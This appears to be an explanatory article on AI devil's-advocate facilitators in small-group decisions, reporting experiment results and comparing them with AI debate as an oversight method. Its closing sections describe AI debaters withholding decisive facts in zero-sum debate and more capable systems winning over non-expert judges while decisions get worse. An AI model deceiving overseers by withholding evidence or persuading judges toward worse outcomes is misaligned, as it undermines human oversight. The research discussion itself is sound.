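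Without the AI system, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) agreed on the right candidate. In each of the two versions with it, 26 of 46 did (56.5%). The experiment didn't separate the three interventions, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from the devil's advocate. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with the AI system were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some may have become better at agreeing rather than at judging the candidates.

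The AI system also seems to have helped people share information. When it addressed the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without it. But Córdova and colleagues note that an AI facilitator in an earlier experiment got people to share more information without reliably making their decisions more accurate.

Participants rated their discussions and the effort involved about the same with and without the AI system, so the intervention seems to have avoided the usual drawback. People value divergent thinking but want it without the conflict that dissent brings, according to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). An AI devil's advocate might offer that, because people wouldn't have to quarrel with a colleague.

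An AI devil's advocate may also help people who already disagree with their group. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group that had one reported feeling less isolated, because "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another junior participant saw little point in the extra effort if the group would reach the same decision anyway. The study hypothesizes that moderate criticism could improve both decisions and satisfaction, while too much could overload people and sour the discussion.

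Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their system would help with a decision that has no correct answer, or no decisive fact for someone to reveal. For example, residents divided over a town's burial ground might already have shared all their information.

### Members with a common goal

Group members in these experiments had reasons to cooperate. Córdova and colleagues paid everyone a bonus if the whole group chose the best candidate, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues entered every member of a successful group in a prize draw. Someone who knew a fact that counted against their favourite candidate could therefore gain by revealing it. In a zero-sum debate, an AI debater with such a fact gains by withholding it and hoping the opponent doesn't raise it. Developers can't reward AI debaters for reaching the right answer together unless they already know that answer.

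The members also made the decision themselves, so nobody needed to persuade an outside judge. They could question an argument, contribute what they knew and change the plan. In the pilot experiment, decisions improved because people combined different pieces of evidence. Two AI debaters with the same information can't improve decisions this way, so any improvement has to come from what they teach the judge.

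The advocates were also no more capable than the people they addressed. A manager can usually follow another manager's objection to a plan, but a human judge may not be able to tell whether a far more capable AI system has found a real flaw. To study this, researchers could pay expert advocates for each verdict they won, let them practise on non-expert judges, and have other experts rate the chosen plans. If the advocates won more often with practice while the ratings fell, the experiment would have reproduced the problem that developers fear in AI debate.
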